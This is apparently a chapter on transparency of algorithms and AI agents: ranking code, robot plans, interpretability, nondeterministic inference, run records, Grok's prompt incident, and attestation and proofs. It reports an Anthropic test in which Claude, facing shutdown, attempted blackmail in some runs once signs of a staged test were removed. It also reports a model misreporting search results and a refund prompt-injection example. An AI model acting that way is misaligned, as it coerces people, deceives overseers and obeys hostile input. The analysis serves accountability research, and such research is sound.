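The weights in X's ranking code multiply the probability that a particular viewer will react to a post, not the number of people who already have. Soon after the August release, people correctly read the weights as 234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, but wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the next day. On average, a report is over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence. If a post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.01% chance of a report, the chance of a like adds 0.05 to its score and the chance of a report subtracts 0.023.

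Careful readers of the code can also disagree. Based on the January code, Engadget reported that the feed drops posts more than a day old. Antipov gives a limit of 48 hours for the August version, while JOPR found that the limit varies by the source of the post and considers a single 48-hour rule too broad.

Other conclusions are much safer. The network scores each post without any information about the other candidates, so a post's initial score cannot depend on its competition. Later rules do compare posts. In JOPR's account, the first post by an author keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, and the one after that 43.75%. These figures fit the formula

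multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where k is the number of posts by the same author that rank above it. However much an author posts, the multiplier never falls below 0.25. Posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow lose another quarter of their score. A user who wonders why a favourite author doesn't fill the whole feed has a complete answer in these rules.

The source code doesn't tell users why a particular post of theirs reached few people. The cause might be a low prediction, a competing post or a label that hides the post from strangers. X has begun to test a tool that shows users their labels. According to Social Media Today, some users can download the labels that X applied to their account and posts over the past month, and an X executive suggested giving this file and the source code to a language model for an explanation. The tool gives users information about their own case,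 but it covers only labels, so they still can't recalculate the ranking score of a post that had none.

The feed's effect on people is even harder to determine from the code. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the posts in their "For You" feeds with those in their "Following" feeds, which contain only posts from accounts they chose. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with things they disagree with. The published weights are consistent with this explanation, since a reply counts in a post's favor whether it is friendly or angry. But the code doesn't show how users respond to posts they dislike, so the researchers had to look at actual feeds to find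 the pattern.

The published rules also go out of date. In the August code, each second that X expects someone to spend on a post adds 0.004 to the post's score, so 125 expected seconds add as much as a like that X predicts with certainty. In October, Musk described new models for predicting reading time and finding posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reported that X had not disclosed how much influence the new models would have.

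### From a feed to a search agent

If a search agent always searches a fixed collection using the user's own words and gives the model the top five results, a reader with the published ranking formula and the collection could work out exactly which five documents the model received.

In many current search agents, the model writes the queries, decides which results to open, and searches again if it isn't satisfied. The ranking formula then covers only the step between the query and the list of results. Suppose that a user asks whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy. The model has a 70% chance of searching for the medicine's name with "pregnancy safety" and a 30% chance of searching for it with "birth defects". A health regulator's page comes first for the first query and doesn't appear at all for the second. If the model opens the page half the time when it sees it, and makes only one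 search, the page will inform 35% of answers:

0.70 × 1 × 0.50 = 0.35

The ranking formula supplies only the 1, and the model supplies the other two numbers. The formula can therefore explain why the regulator's page was at the top of the list, but not the rest of the calculation. If the agent uses another company's search engine, the developer might not have the formula to disclose.

When Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, a published formula for X's search results could have explained why one of his posts came up before another, but not why Grok was searching for his posts. A list of websites that the harness refuses to open is more informative because it applies to every query the model might write.

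### Reactive plans

Some robots have written rules for the whole of their behaviour. A *reactive plan* is a list of conditions and actions in order of priority. Many times a second, the robot's program goes through the list from the top and carries out the first action whose condition is true. A simple plan for a small robot that looks for people might be:

```
1. If an obstacle is very close:      stop and turn away
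2. If it is time to save the battery: sleep
3. If the heat sensor finds a person: flash the lights
4. Otherwise:                         drive forward
```

Suppose the robot finds a person while it is about to hit a chair. Conditions 1 and 3 are both true, so it turns away from the chair and does not flash its lights. Anyone who can read the list can predict this, and can also know that the robot will never flash its lights while its sensors report a close obstacle. Given the same sensor readings and timer value, the robot will do the same thing every time. Real plans are longer and often have smaller plans nested inside them, but they work the same way.

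The plan can't show whether the sensors are right. If the robot flashes its lights at a warm radiator, the program has worked as written, and an observer who has the plan can narrow the problem down to the heat sensor. With a language model, a strange action could come from the input, the weights or random sampling.

### Showing people a robot's plan as it runs

In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, tested whether seeing a robot's reactive plan helps people understand the robot. Their small wheeled robot explored its surroundings, avoided obstacles, looked for people and occasionally slept to save power. Their software displayed the plan as a diagram and lit up each part when the robot used it.

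In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot online. One group saw only the robot, while the other also saw the live diagram. In the second, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot move around a pen, with a screen beside it that was either on or off. Participants then answered questions about what the robot was doing and why, and the researchers scored their answers for accuracy from 0 to 6.

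In both experiments, people who saw only the robot scored just under 2 on average, and those who also saw the plan scored about 3.5. In one experiment, people who saw the plan were also more likely to believe that the robot was "thinking", which the researchers had not expected. The display didn't change people's view of how intelligent the robot was.

This is good evidence that the display helped, since the improvement was large and appeared in two quite different settings. But even with the plan in front of them, people got only a little over half the available points. The questions were also about behaviour participants had just watched, and some participants may have picked up the answers from the labels on the diagram. The experiments don't show whether participants could have predicted what the robot would do in a new situation.

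It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the plan and how much from the lights, because Wortham and colleagues compared the live display only with no display. A third group with a printed plan would have separated the two effects. A printed plan is static disclosure, the same before and after every run. The live display added run data by showing which rule was in control at each moment, so a viewer who saw the robot stop could tell whether it had found an obstacle or gone to sleep. D'Oro and colleagues also combine control algorithms with sensor data in their example of a transparent humanoid. This combination is informative for a reactive robot because the rule and the sensor reading together give the full reason for an action.

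### Robots with learned control

Many of the most capable robots of 2026 have no such list of rules. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, a neural network produces the movements from camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. Nobody wrote a rule for how to grasp each object, so reading the robot's code would not show which objects it was likely to drop.

Such a robot can still have some written control code. When Google DeepMind introduced the first Gemini Robotics models in 2025, it described connecting them to separate safety controllers for each type of robot, which avoid collisions, limit the force of contact and keep the machine stable. These work like the permission check in a coding agent. Suppose that the controller limits the grip to 20 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a two-kilogram weight:

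applied force = min(force the model requests, 20 newtons)

If the model requests 15 newtons, the hand applies 15, and if it requests 80, the hand applies 20. Someone who reads this line knows the strongest grip the program will command, whatever the model has learned, but not whether the robot will pick up the right object. A household robot could throw away an important letter without exceeding any limit on force, speed or balance.

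The hand-written part of control programs may shrink further. In January 2026, the robotics company Figure announced that a neural network in its Helix 02 system had replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code for controlling the robot's body. Readers could previously expect a control program to include code for balance, but in that robot balance is learned too. Motor limits and an emergency stop are easier to keep as ordinary code, because they don't require the program to recognise objects or plan a movement.

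Developers can also give a learned robot a live display, but it will not reveal the same thing as the one in Bristol. There, the line that lit up on the small robot's diagram was what made the robot act. Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, writes out steps in ordinary language before it moves, and a screen could show them to anyone nearby. But a sentence such as "I will pick up the blue cup" is itself an output of the model, and the movement that follows may not match it.

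## What the weights, the random draw and the run's own data leave hidden

Anyone who has a reactive robot's rules and its current sensor readings can work out what it will do next. To predict a language-model agent's next action, a reader with the code and prompts would also need to know what the weights do with a given context, how the random draw comes out, and what text the agent has picked up since the run began. A developer can disclose some of each, but even full disclosure wouldn't make all of it understandable.

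### Weights that anyone can download and nobody can read

Anyone with enough hardware can keep an unchanging copy of an open-weight model, run it thousands of times on the same folder, or record its internal activity while it works. Users of a closed model can do only what its owner's service allows.

But the owner of a copy can't look up how the model treats old tax returns. X labelled each of its ranking weights with the reaction it applied to, while a weight in a language model has only a position, such as row 2,113 and column 87 of a table in the fortieth layer. Each weight helps process texts on many subjects, and its effect depends on a huge number of others.

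The weights also don't show where a habit came from. Training uses documents to make small adjustments to the weights, and Hohensinner and colleagues point out that the finished weights contain no links back to those documents.

Yoo (2024) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that even a published list of variables and their weights can hide discrimination, because a permitted variable can stand in for a forbidden one, as a postcode can for race. Yoo wants developers to also disclose information about their training data and pre-release tests, and to keep evaluating their systems after release.

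### What Anthropic found inside Claude

Researchers can learn more from the numbers a model computes as it reads. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers and updates it layer by layer. After the last layer, it converts the list into a score for every token that could come next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes a way to translate the intermediate lists into words.

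Their tool, the Jacobian lens, depends on calculating how a small change in one of these lists would change what the model writes, immediately and later. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand ordinary texts to get an internal pattern for each token in the vocabulary that makes the model more likely to produce that token at some point. Applying the lens to a new list gives a ranking of the words the model is most disposed to say, including words it never writes.

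In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", as well as "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown.

To test whether signs that the scenario was fake affected the model's decision, the researchers removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and 26 related words and fragments. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the patterns.

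| | Patterns intact | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The code and the prompt were the same in both conditions, so nobody could have predicted this difference from them. The result shows that some of the model's good behaviour in this scenario depended on an internal sign that the situation was staged. Most of it did not, since the model still declined to blackmail anyone in 167 runs without the patterns. The 28 patterns may also have other functions in the model, so removing them could have affected more than its suspicion of a test.

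The lens also shows only concepts that fit in a single token. It lists words without the relations between them, so "threat" doesn't reveal who is threatening whom. The researchers couldn't make sense of some of the lists, and they found that well-practised skills, such as continuing a text in Spanish, can bypass these patterns. A reading with no suspicious words is therefore weak evidence that the model is doing nothing suspicious.

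Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights, but they can use the method on open-weight models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) links to code for the lens and reports that Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

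In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine, in a finite time, whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. People sometimes cite it as proof that nobody can tell from code what a program will do, but that claim is broader than what Rice proved.

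An example shows why. Suppose that someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever outputs the word DELETE. They could take any program Q and build a new one from it:

```
run Q, hiding its output
output DELETE
```

The new program outputs DELETE only if Q eventually finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

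The theorem rules out a single checker for all programs, but people can still prove facts about a particular program. A reader who sees that a harness stops after fifty tool calls has found a simple proof of this kind. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger one, for a new program that runs language models for many users at once. The proof, which was checked by computer, shows that the program always computes the same scores for the same text, however busy the server is. It assumes that a few parts, such as a compiler, work correctly. It covers every possible text and doesn't require anyone to understand the weights, but it doesn't show what any of the scores will be.

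Models are hard to predict because they have too many possible inputs to check, not because of Rice's theorem. The theorem depends on the possibility that a program runs forever, while one pass through a model always ends after a fixed amount of arithmetic. In principle, someone could answer any question about a single pass by trying every input, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^10, or 10^50, possible inputs that are just ten tokens long.

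### Why the same request can get different answers

The probabilities in the random draw depend on a setting as well as on the model's scores. This setting, called the *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading options. If option i has score sᵢ, then

probability of i = e^(sᵢ/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(sⱼ/T) over all options j)

Take the folder-tidying agent's three possible commands, and treat the choice between them as a single draw (a real model draws one token at a time). If their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 70%, 25% and 5%, lower temperatures change them as follows:

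| Command | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by type | 70% | 88% | 100% |
| Sort by date | 25% | 11% | 0% |
| Delete duplicates | 5% | 0.5% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the option with the highest score. Halving the temperature makes the deletion about eleven times rarer, even with the same prompt and weights. Some users can't change the temperature, because Claude Sonnet 5 ignores that setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

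A temperature of zero removes the random draw, so identical requests should get identical answers. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by giving a Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

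The differences start with rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because it rounds away each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch and orders its sums in whatever way is fastest for that batch's size, which depends on how many people are using the service. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then chooses every later token based on a different text.

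An agent's answer can depend on the requests other people send to the same server, which users can't find in the agent's code. If the server received exactly the same requests from everyone, it would produce exactly the same output. Many engineers had attributed the variation to processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab got identical results when it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip.

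### What engineers have fixed since

Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers once it made the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, a workload took 55 seconds instead of the normal 26, or 42 after some improvements.

Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on this idea. Qin and colleagues tested two versions of each mode, checking whether a model's scores stayed exactly the same when the server handled the same text differently. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four versions produced identical scores every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category, including when the server reused work from an earlier request. A small difference in scores often leaves the generated text unchanged, but these modes can't guarantee that.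 Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it was slower than the two programs' standard modes.

Companies may still avoid these fixes because they can slow servers down. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that a fixed order of addition can cut the work a server completes by up to 74%. They recovered much of the loss by processing each prompt on its own and then padding every batch to the same size. Their guarantee of repeatability doesn't apply if the hardware or software version changes. *LLM-42* (January 2026) described repeatable modes as largely confined to debugging and verification, so a commercial agent's answers may not be repeatable.

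### How small chances add up

An agent that takes its likeliest action 90% of the time seldom does so for twenty steps in a row. Even if the figure is 98%, and a reader somehow knows the likeliest action at every step, the chance that the agent takes it at all of 50 steps is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

The agent therefore follows the whole predicted path in about 36% of runs. By step 35, it is more likely than not to have left the path. It would have to take the most likely action 99.8% of the time to have a 90% chance of following all 50 steps.

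This calculation assumes the chance is the same at every step, and it counts even harmless departures, such as reading two files in the opposite order. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in all. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

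The differences affected whether the agents succeeded. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview fixed 34.4% of the bugs in an average run. Given five attempts, it fixed 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make success rates steadier, and in the other harness it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found a wider gap on one expense-claim task, where a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

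An agent can reach the same decision in repeated runs but take different steps to get there. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gave agents invented problems with financial data. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 tried each of 50 problems three times. All three recorded decisions agreed on 84% of the problems, but the agent used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. One problem involved a trade with a negative price. The recorded decision was "quarantine" in all three runs, but the agent called the tool for alerting a human in only one. Someone who correctly predicted the decision still would not have known whether the agent would try to alert anyone.

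### What the agent reads during a run

A published harness shows where web pages, files, stored notes and other agents' messages enter the context, but not what they will contain. A web page may change between two searches. If a sub-agent reads ten files and returns a one-paragraph summary, the main agent may act on that paragraph without receiving the files.

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs a run record that includes this material. For the tax return that the folder-tidying agent moved to "Old", the record should contain the following:

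| Contents of the run record | What the investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| The full context at that step, word for word | Whether the file listing had the right date, or an earlier message mentioned clearing out old papers |
| The model version and the settings actually sent | Whether a new run would test the same system |
| The model's raw output and the harness's reading of it | Whether the model requested this move or the harness misread the request |
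| The permission verdict and its source | Whether a rule, another model or the user allowed the move |
| Each tool call with its inputs, results, errors and retries | What the agent did to the file, and whether it worked the first time |
| The contents of the folder beforehand | What a new run should start from |
| Messages between agents, and which ones depended on which | Whether the main agent acted on a sub-agent's mistake |

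Khatchadourian recommends recording most of these items. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which deals with groups of agents, adds the dependencies between their exchanges.

Records that look complete can still be wrong. Khatchadourian's logs listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the program had never sent that setting. When the program couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's output for a data problem, it recorded "quarantine" by default, and the logs don't distinguish these defaults from the agent's decisions. Some of the 84% agreement may therefore come from the program's defaults. The raw outputs would have shown which decisions the agent actually made.

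Many records also leave out text that an investigator needs. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared its own format with five existing ones and found that none of the five kept enough content to resend an agent's requests word for word. The team released 10,056 fully recorded sessions containing 241,674 model calls.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a shorter standard record for audits, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It includes a summary of the agent's plan, its tool calls and results, and *hashes* of the evidence. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code almost certainly changes if the file does. An auditor who has the original files can use the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the files, but people without the files can't tell from the hashes what they contained.

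A user may be unable to read even a complete record, because parts of it can be encrypted, as Codex's reasoning is.

### What replaying a run can explain

Some replay tools repeat a run without using the model to make new decisions. *AgentReplay* (2026), which measures server performance, follows the recorded steps and imitates the delays of the original tools. This is safe because it doesn't repeat actions such as moving files, but it doesn't explain why the model made a strange decision. If an investigator instead reruns the agent with live tools and gets a different result, the cause might be the model or a web page that has changed since the first run.

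A third method is to go back to one step and let the model choose again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. To find the step responsible, Shah's program keeps everything before a chosen step the same, has the model redo that step and continue from there, and repeats this many times. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

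| Step redone | Runs that still end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 44 of 100 |
| Deciding to give the refund | 45 of 100 |
| Issuing the refund | 100 of 100 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100 of 100 |

Redoing the order lookup prevents many refunds, but only because the model then has to decide again. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still changes the outcome. In this case, that step is the decision, even though the money moved one step later.

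Sometimes a failure requires mistakes at two steps, and correcting either one would prevent it. Shah's program then divides the responsibility by measuring each step's effect in many combinations with the others. In a test where two of three steps were equally responsible, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to the third. Shah checked the method on artificial cases with known causes and used simulated tools, so its accuracy on real failures is unknown. Reading the record alone doesn't seem to work well, at least for language models. Shah reports that the best model identified the responsible step in only about 14% of cases on a standard test.

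A result can sometimes be traced without repeating the run exactly. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that tracing a result requires its inputs, the material the agent used and the check that accepted the result, even if the model would write something different next time. Such a record may be enough to show who or what approved a refund.

Replay still can't explain why the model gave the refund such a high probability. An ablation could confirm that the hidden instruction was a cause, but it wouldn't show how this model's weights led it to follow the instruction when a model with different weights might not have.

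### Three explanations of one decision

The blackmail scenario lets readers compare algorithmic disclosure with the verbalized and mechanistic explanations that ADEPTS places above it. The decision to be explained comes from a run in which Sonnet 4.5, with its internal patterns intact, read the emails and made no threat.

| Explanation | What it can contribute | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
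| Algorithmic: code and prompts | Whether the assistant was able to send a threat, and what instructions it had | A reader may give an instruction credit for a decision it didn't affect |
| Verbalized: the model's written reasoning | A reason for this particular decision | The reason may be incomplete, exaggerated or untrue |
| Mechanistic: the Jacobian lens and the removal of patterns | Concepts that were active before the model wrote anything, and the effect of removing them | The lens may miss or misname a concept, and removing a pattern may have side effects |

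If the code let the assistant send email without approval, a reader could rule out a permission check as the reason it didn't send the threat. The reader couldn't tell whether a system prompt rule against harming employees was the reason, because the model might have behaved the same way without it.

When the researchers didn't intervene, the model typically began its written reasoning by describing the situation as "clearly a test of my ethics". This suspicion was relevant, but it explained much less of the model's behaviour than it seemed to. After the researchers removed the signs of suspicion, the model still declined to blackmail in 93% of runs, often writing that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation.

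A model's written text can also omit important information. In another Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research and received fabricated results alleging misconduct at the company. Its reply didn't mention them and described invented research progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results. A run record would have shown the user the results, but not that the model had internally marked them as fake.

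The mechanistic evidence is the best of the three for the blackmail decision because the researchers changed the suspected cause and counted what happened. But a rate across 180 runs can't establish whether this run would have ended in blackmail without the patterns, since the model would probably have declined anyway. The method also requires access to the weights. A user without them could rewrite the emails to make the scenario more believable and run it many times, though the new wording might affect the decision in other ways.

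## Checking that what is shown is what runs

Published code and prompts help explain an agent's behaviour only if the agent is running them. On July 8, 2025, the X account of xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub since May, but the version the public could read that day didn't include the lines that xAI later blamed for the posts.

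### Grok's public prompt and the one it was running

xAI had changed the public prompt over the July 4 weekend, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. On the morning of July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, quoted a programmer who put Grok's more conservative answers down to the new lines. Two days later Willison guessed that the same lines had led to the posts about Hitler.

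xAI then gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company had updated some code "upstream" of the bot, and this code added a set of retired instructions to what the model received. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said that it had run ablations and traced the behaviour to three of the added lines.

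| In the public prompt | Added by the upstream code and blamed by xAI |
|---|---|
| Assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" | Grok is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" |
| Do not avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Understand the tone, context and language of the post, and reflect them in the reply |
| Look for diverse sources that represent all parties | Reply "just like a human" and keep it engaging |

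A reader of the repository could have known that xAI had just given Grok more freedom to be provocative, and that change affected its answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under its successive prompts. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt, citing a lack of neutral statistics, but answered under the July prompt.

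The same reader couldn't have known that the bot had also been told to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI thought this was why Grok repeated hate speech from other people's posts. A copy of the company's statement on a Dutch website, *Groks instructies*, lists eleven added instructions. One told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", which had been in the prompt xAI published in May. A reader might have recognised the phrase but had no sign that it was back in use. Willison couldn't find the line about offending people anywhere in the published history.

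Outsiders can't confirm xAI's account either, because the company gave no figures from its ablations. The Decoder reports that after the posts, xAI also removed the line in Grok 3's public prompt that allowed it to be politically incorrect, which suggests that the company had doubts about that line too. Willison quotes a programmer, Ian Bicking, who objected that a small change to the prompt doesn't turn other companies' models racist. If Bicking is right, the model was part of the cause, which a prompt history wouldn't have shown.

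Willison wanted the repository to update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. That would have prevented delays, but it might not have shown the July change, because the extra lines came from code outside the prompt file. Someone checking Grok would have needed the final context the model received, or all the code that assembled it.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with releasing its prompts regularly. In September 2026 xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had updated its ranking code and its coding agent, Grok Build, that month, but had last updated the prompts on November 18, 2025. Grok's prompts may have stayed the same for those ten months, but a reader of the page has no way to check.

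### Six ways a published copy can mislead

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Old version | The agent has moved on since the developer last updated the repository |
| Partial publication | Anthropic's published Claude prompts leave out the tool descriptions |
| Remote feature flag | The developer's server switches on code that was inactive when a reader checked it |
| Server-side text | OpenAI's server controls the system message in Codex |
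| Model routing | Gemini CLI can send two steps of one run to different models |
| Silent model update | A company changes the weights and keeps the model's name |

Providers have a financial reason for some of these changes. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could make a model cheaper to run without telling customers: store the weights with fewer digits (*quantization*), skip layers, shorten the context, reduce the time the model spends reasoning, or reuse an answer to a similar question. If the provider does this for only a few requests, a customer can't detect it from the text of the answers. Publishing a hash of the weights doesn't solve the problem, as aneralabs points out, because the hash doesn't show which weights handled a particular request.

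The checks below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the user still has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local run with a request log | An open-source agent and a program that records its traffic | The exact text sent to the model's server | The company running the model | An hour or two for a programmer |
| Signed release and reproducible build | Source code, build tools and a signature | Whether the installed program came from that source | The makers of the build tools | Developer time to make builds repeatable |
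| Append-only log | A hash of every release | A history that nobody can quietly rewrite | The company, to run what it lists | Little computing, but someone has to keep watch |
| Attestation | A measurement signed by the server's hardware | Evidence of which program the server is running | The chip's maker | Suitable chips and published measurements |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the model, the input and the answer | Accept or reject | The cryptography and the checking program | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary processing |

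### Checks on the user's own machine

A user who installs the open-source folder-tidying agent can point it at a small recording program instead of the model's server. The recorder saves each request and forwards it to the server. After asking the agent to "tidy this folder", the user can compare the exact context it sent with the published prompt line by line. The saved requests also show any changes a remote flag makes to the prompt or the tool list. The user can't tell from the log what the server adds afterwards or which model answers, but can check both by running an open-weight model on the same computer, with no outside server.

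Most people install a ready-made program rather than building it from source code. A *signed release* comes with a signature that the developer makes from the file's hash and a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the keyholder issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. But the signature doesn't show which source code the developer used to build the program.

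Released software can differ from its public source code. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems. The attacker, who had become a maintainer of the project, had put a crucial part of the back door in the release archives but not in the public repository, so programmers who read only the repository would have missed that part.

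A *reproducible build* can catch such a difference. Two people who compile the same source with the same tools should get bit-for-bit identical files. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as including the time of day, so developers have to remove these variations first. If a user's own build then has the same hash as the developer's release, the release came from that source. A build from the public XZ repository would not have matched the compromised release.

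### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

The owner of a GitHub repository can delete or rewrite its history. An *append-only log* makes this detectable by combining the hashes of all its entries into one short value, the root. With four releases, the calculation is:

```
h12  = hash(h1, h2)
h34  = hash(h3, h4)
root = hash(h12, h34)
```

To prove that release 3 is in the log, the operator supplies h4 and h12, and the user recalculates the root. In a log of a million releases, the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. Changing any old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the change. Outsiders also have to compare the roots they receive, since a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show each to different people.

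Web browsers already rely on logs like this. Chrome rejects a public website's security certificate if it doesn't appear in them. This rejection matters because a log alone doesn't force anyone to use what is in it. If xAI had logged every change to Grok's assembled context, outsiders could have seen the eleven extra instructions soon after 11 p.m. on July 7. But a log of only the main prompt file would have shown nothing unusual while the upstream code added them.

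### Attestation and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

*Attestation* uses the server's hardware to supply the missing evidence. A security chip computes hashes of the software that the server loads as it starts. The chip signs these hashes with a key that its maker vouches for, and the user's device compares them with a published list. The device also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signature, so the server can't reuse an old signature.

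Apple combines attestation with a public log in Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple adds the measurements of every production release to the log. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's signed measurement against the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it. Researchers can download the releases and run them on a Mac.

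Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, because it designs the chips, writes the software and operates the service. It has published source code for only some components, so researchers must study much of the system in compiled form. Even so, Apple can't put different software on a server and keep receiving requests unless it lists the new release, where researchers could find it, or defeats its own hardware protections.

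Other companies can buy the necessary hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern processors and some AI chips support attestation, and dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*, describes a service, Tinfoil, that links a commitment to a model's weights with the server's measurement. The guarantee depends on the chip. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA doesn't claim that its H100 protects against sophisticated physical attacks. Song adds that this approach doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

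Some attestation schemes are more for the provider than the user. In a design that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in June 2025, a chip measures each stage of a server's start-up, and another server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match the expected values. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the design as a way to protect model weights and users' data. For users to check what was running, Anthropic would also have to publish the expected values and let users' devices compare the server's measurements with them.

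An attestation covers only what the chip measures. If a server loads its system prompt from a database after starting up, someone can edit the prompt without changing the measurement.

### Proving an answer without showing the model

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argued that disclosing source code is neither enough to hold an automated decision to account nor always necessary. It isn't enough because an applicant who reads the code can't tell whether an agency used it on their case. Random draws make this worse, because an official could rerun a fair visa lottery program until a favoured applicant won, and the published code would look the same.

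Their solution is for the agency to publish a *commitment* to its program and its random numbers before making any decisions. A commitment is a short code that fixes a file without revealing it, so the agency can't substitute another file later. For each decision, the agency then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone confirm that the committed program produced the result without seeing the program. The agency therefore doesn't need to disclose the program if the only question is whether it applied the same rule to everyone. A tax office could show that it chose audits consistently without teaching people how to avoid them. Applicants who want to argue that the rule is unfair would still need to know what it is.

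The method would suit X's ranking code because the company doesn't publish the network behind its feed. In 2023 Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed that Twitter commit to its ranking model and prove that individual results came from it. Language models are much larger, and until recently proofs for them were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

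Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for any one token (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for smaller models and longer texts.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
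| Tokens in one proof | 1,024 | 4,096 |
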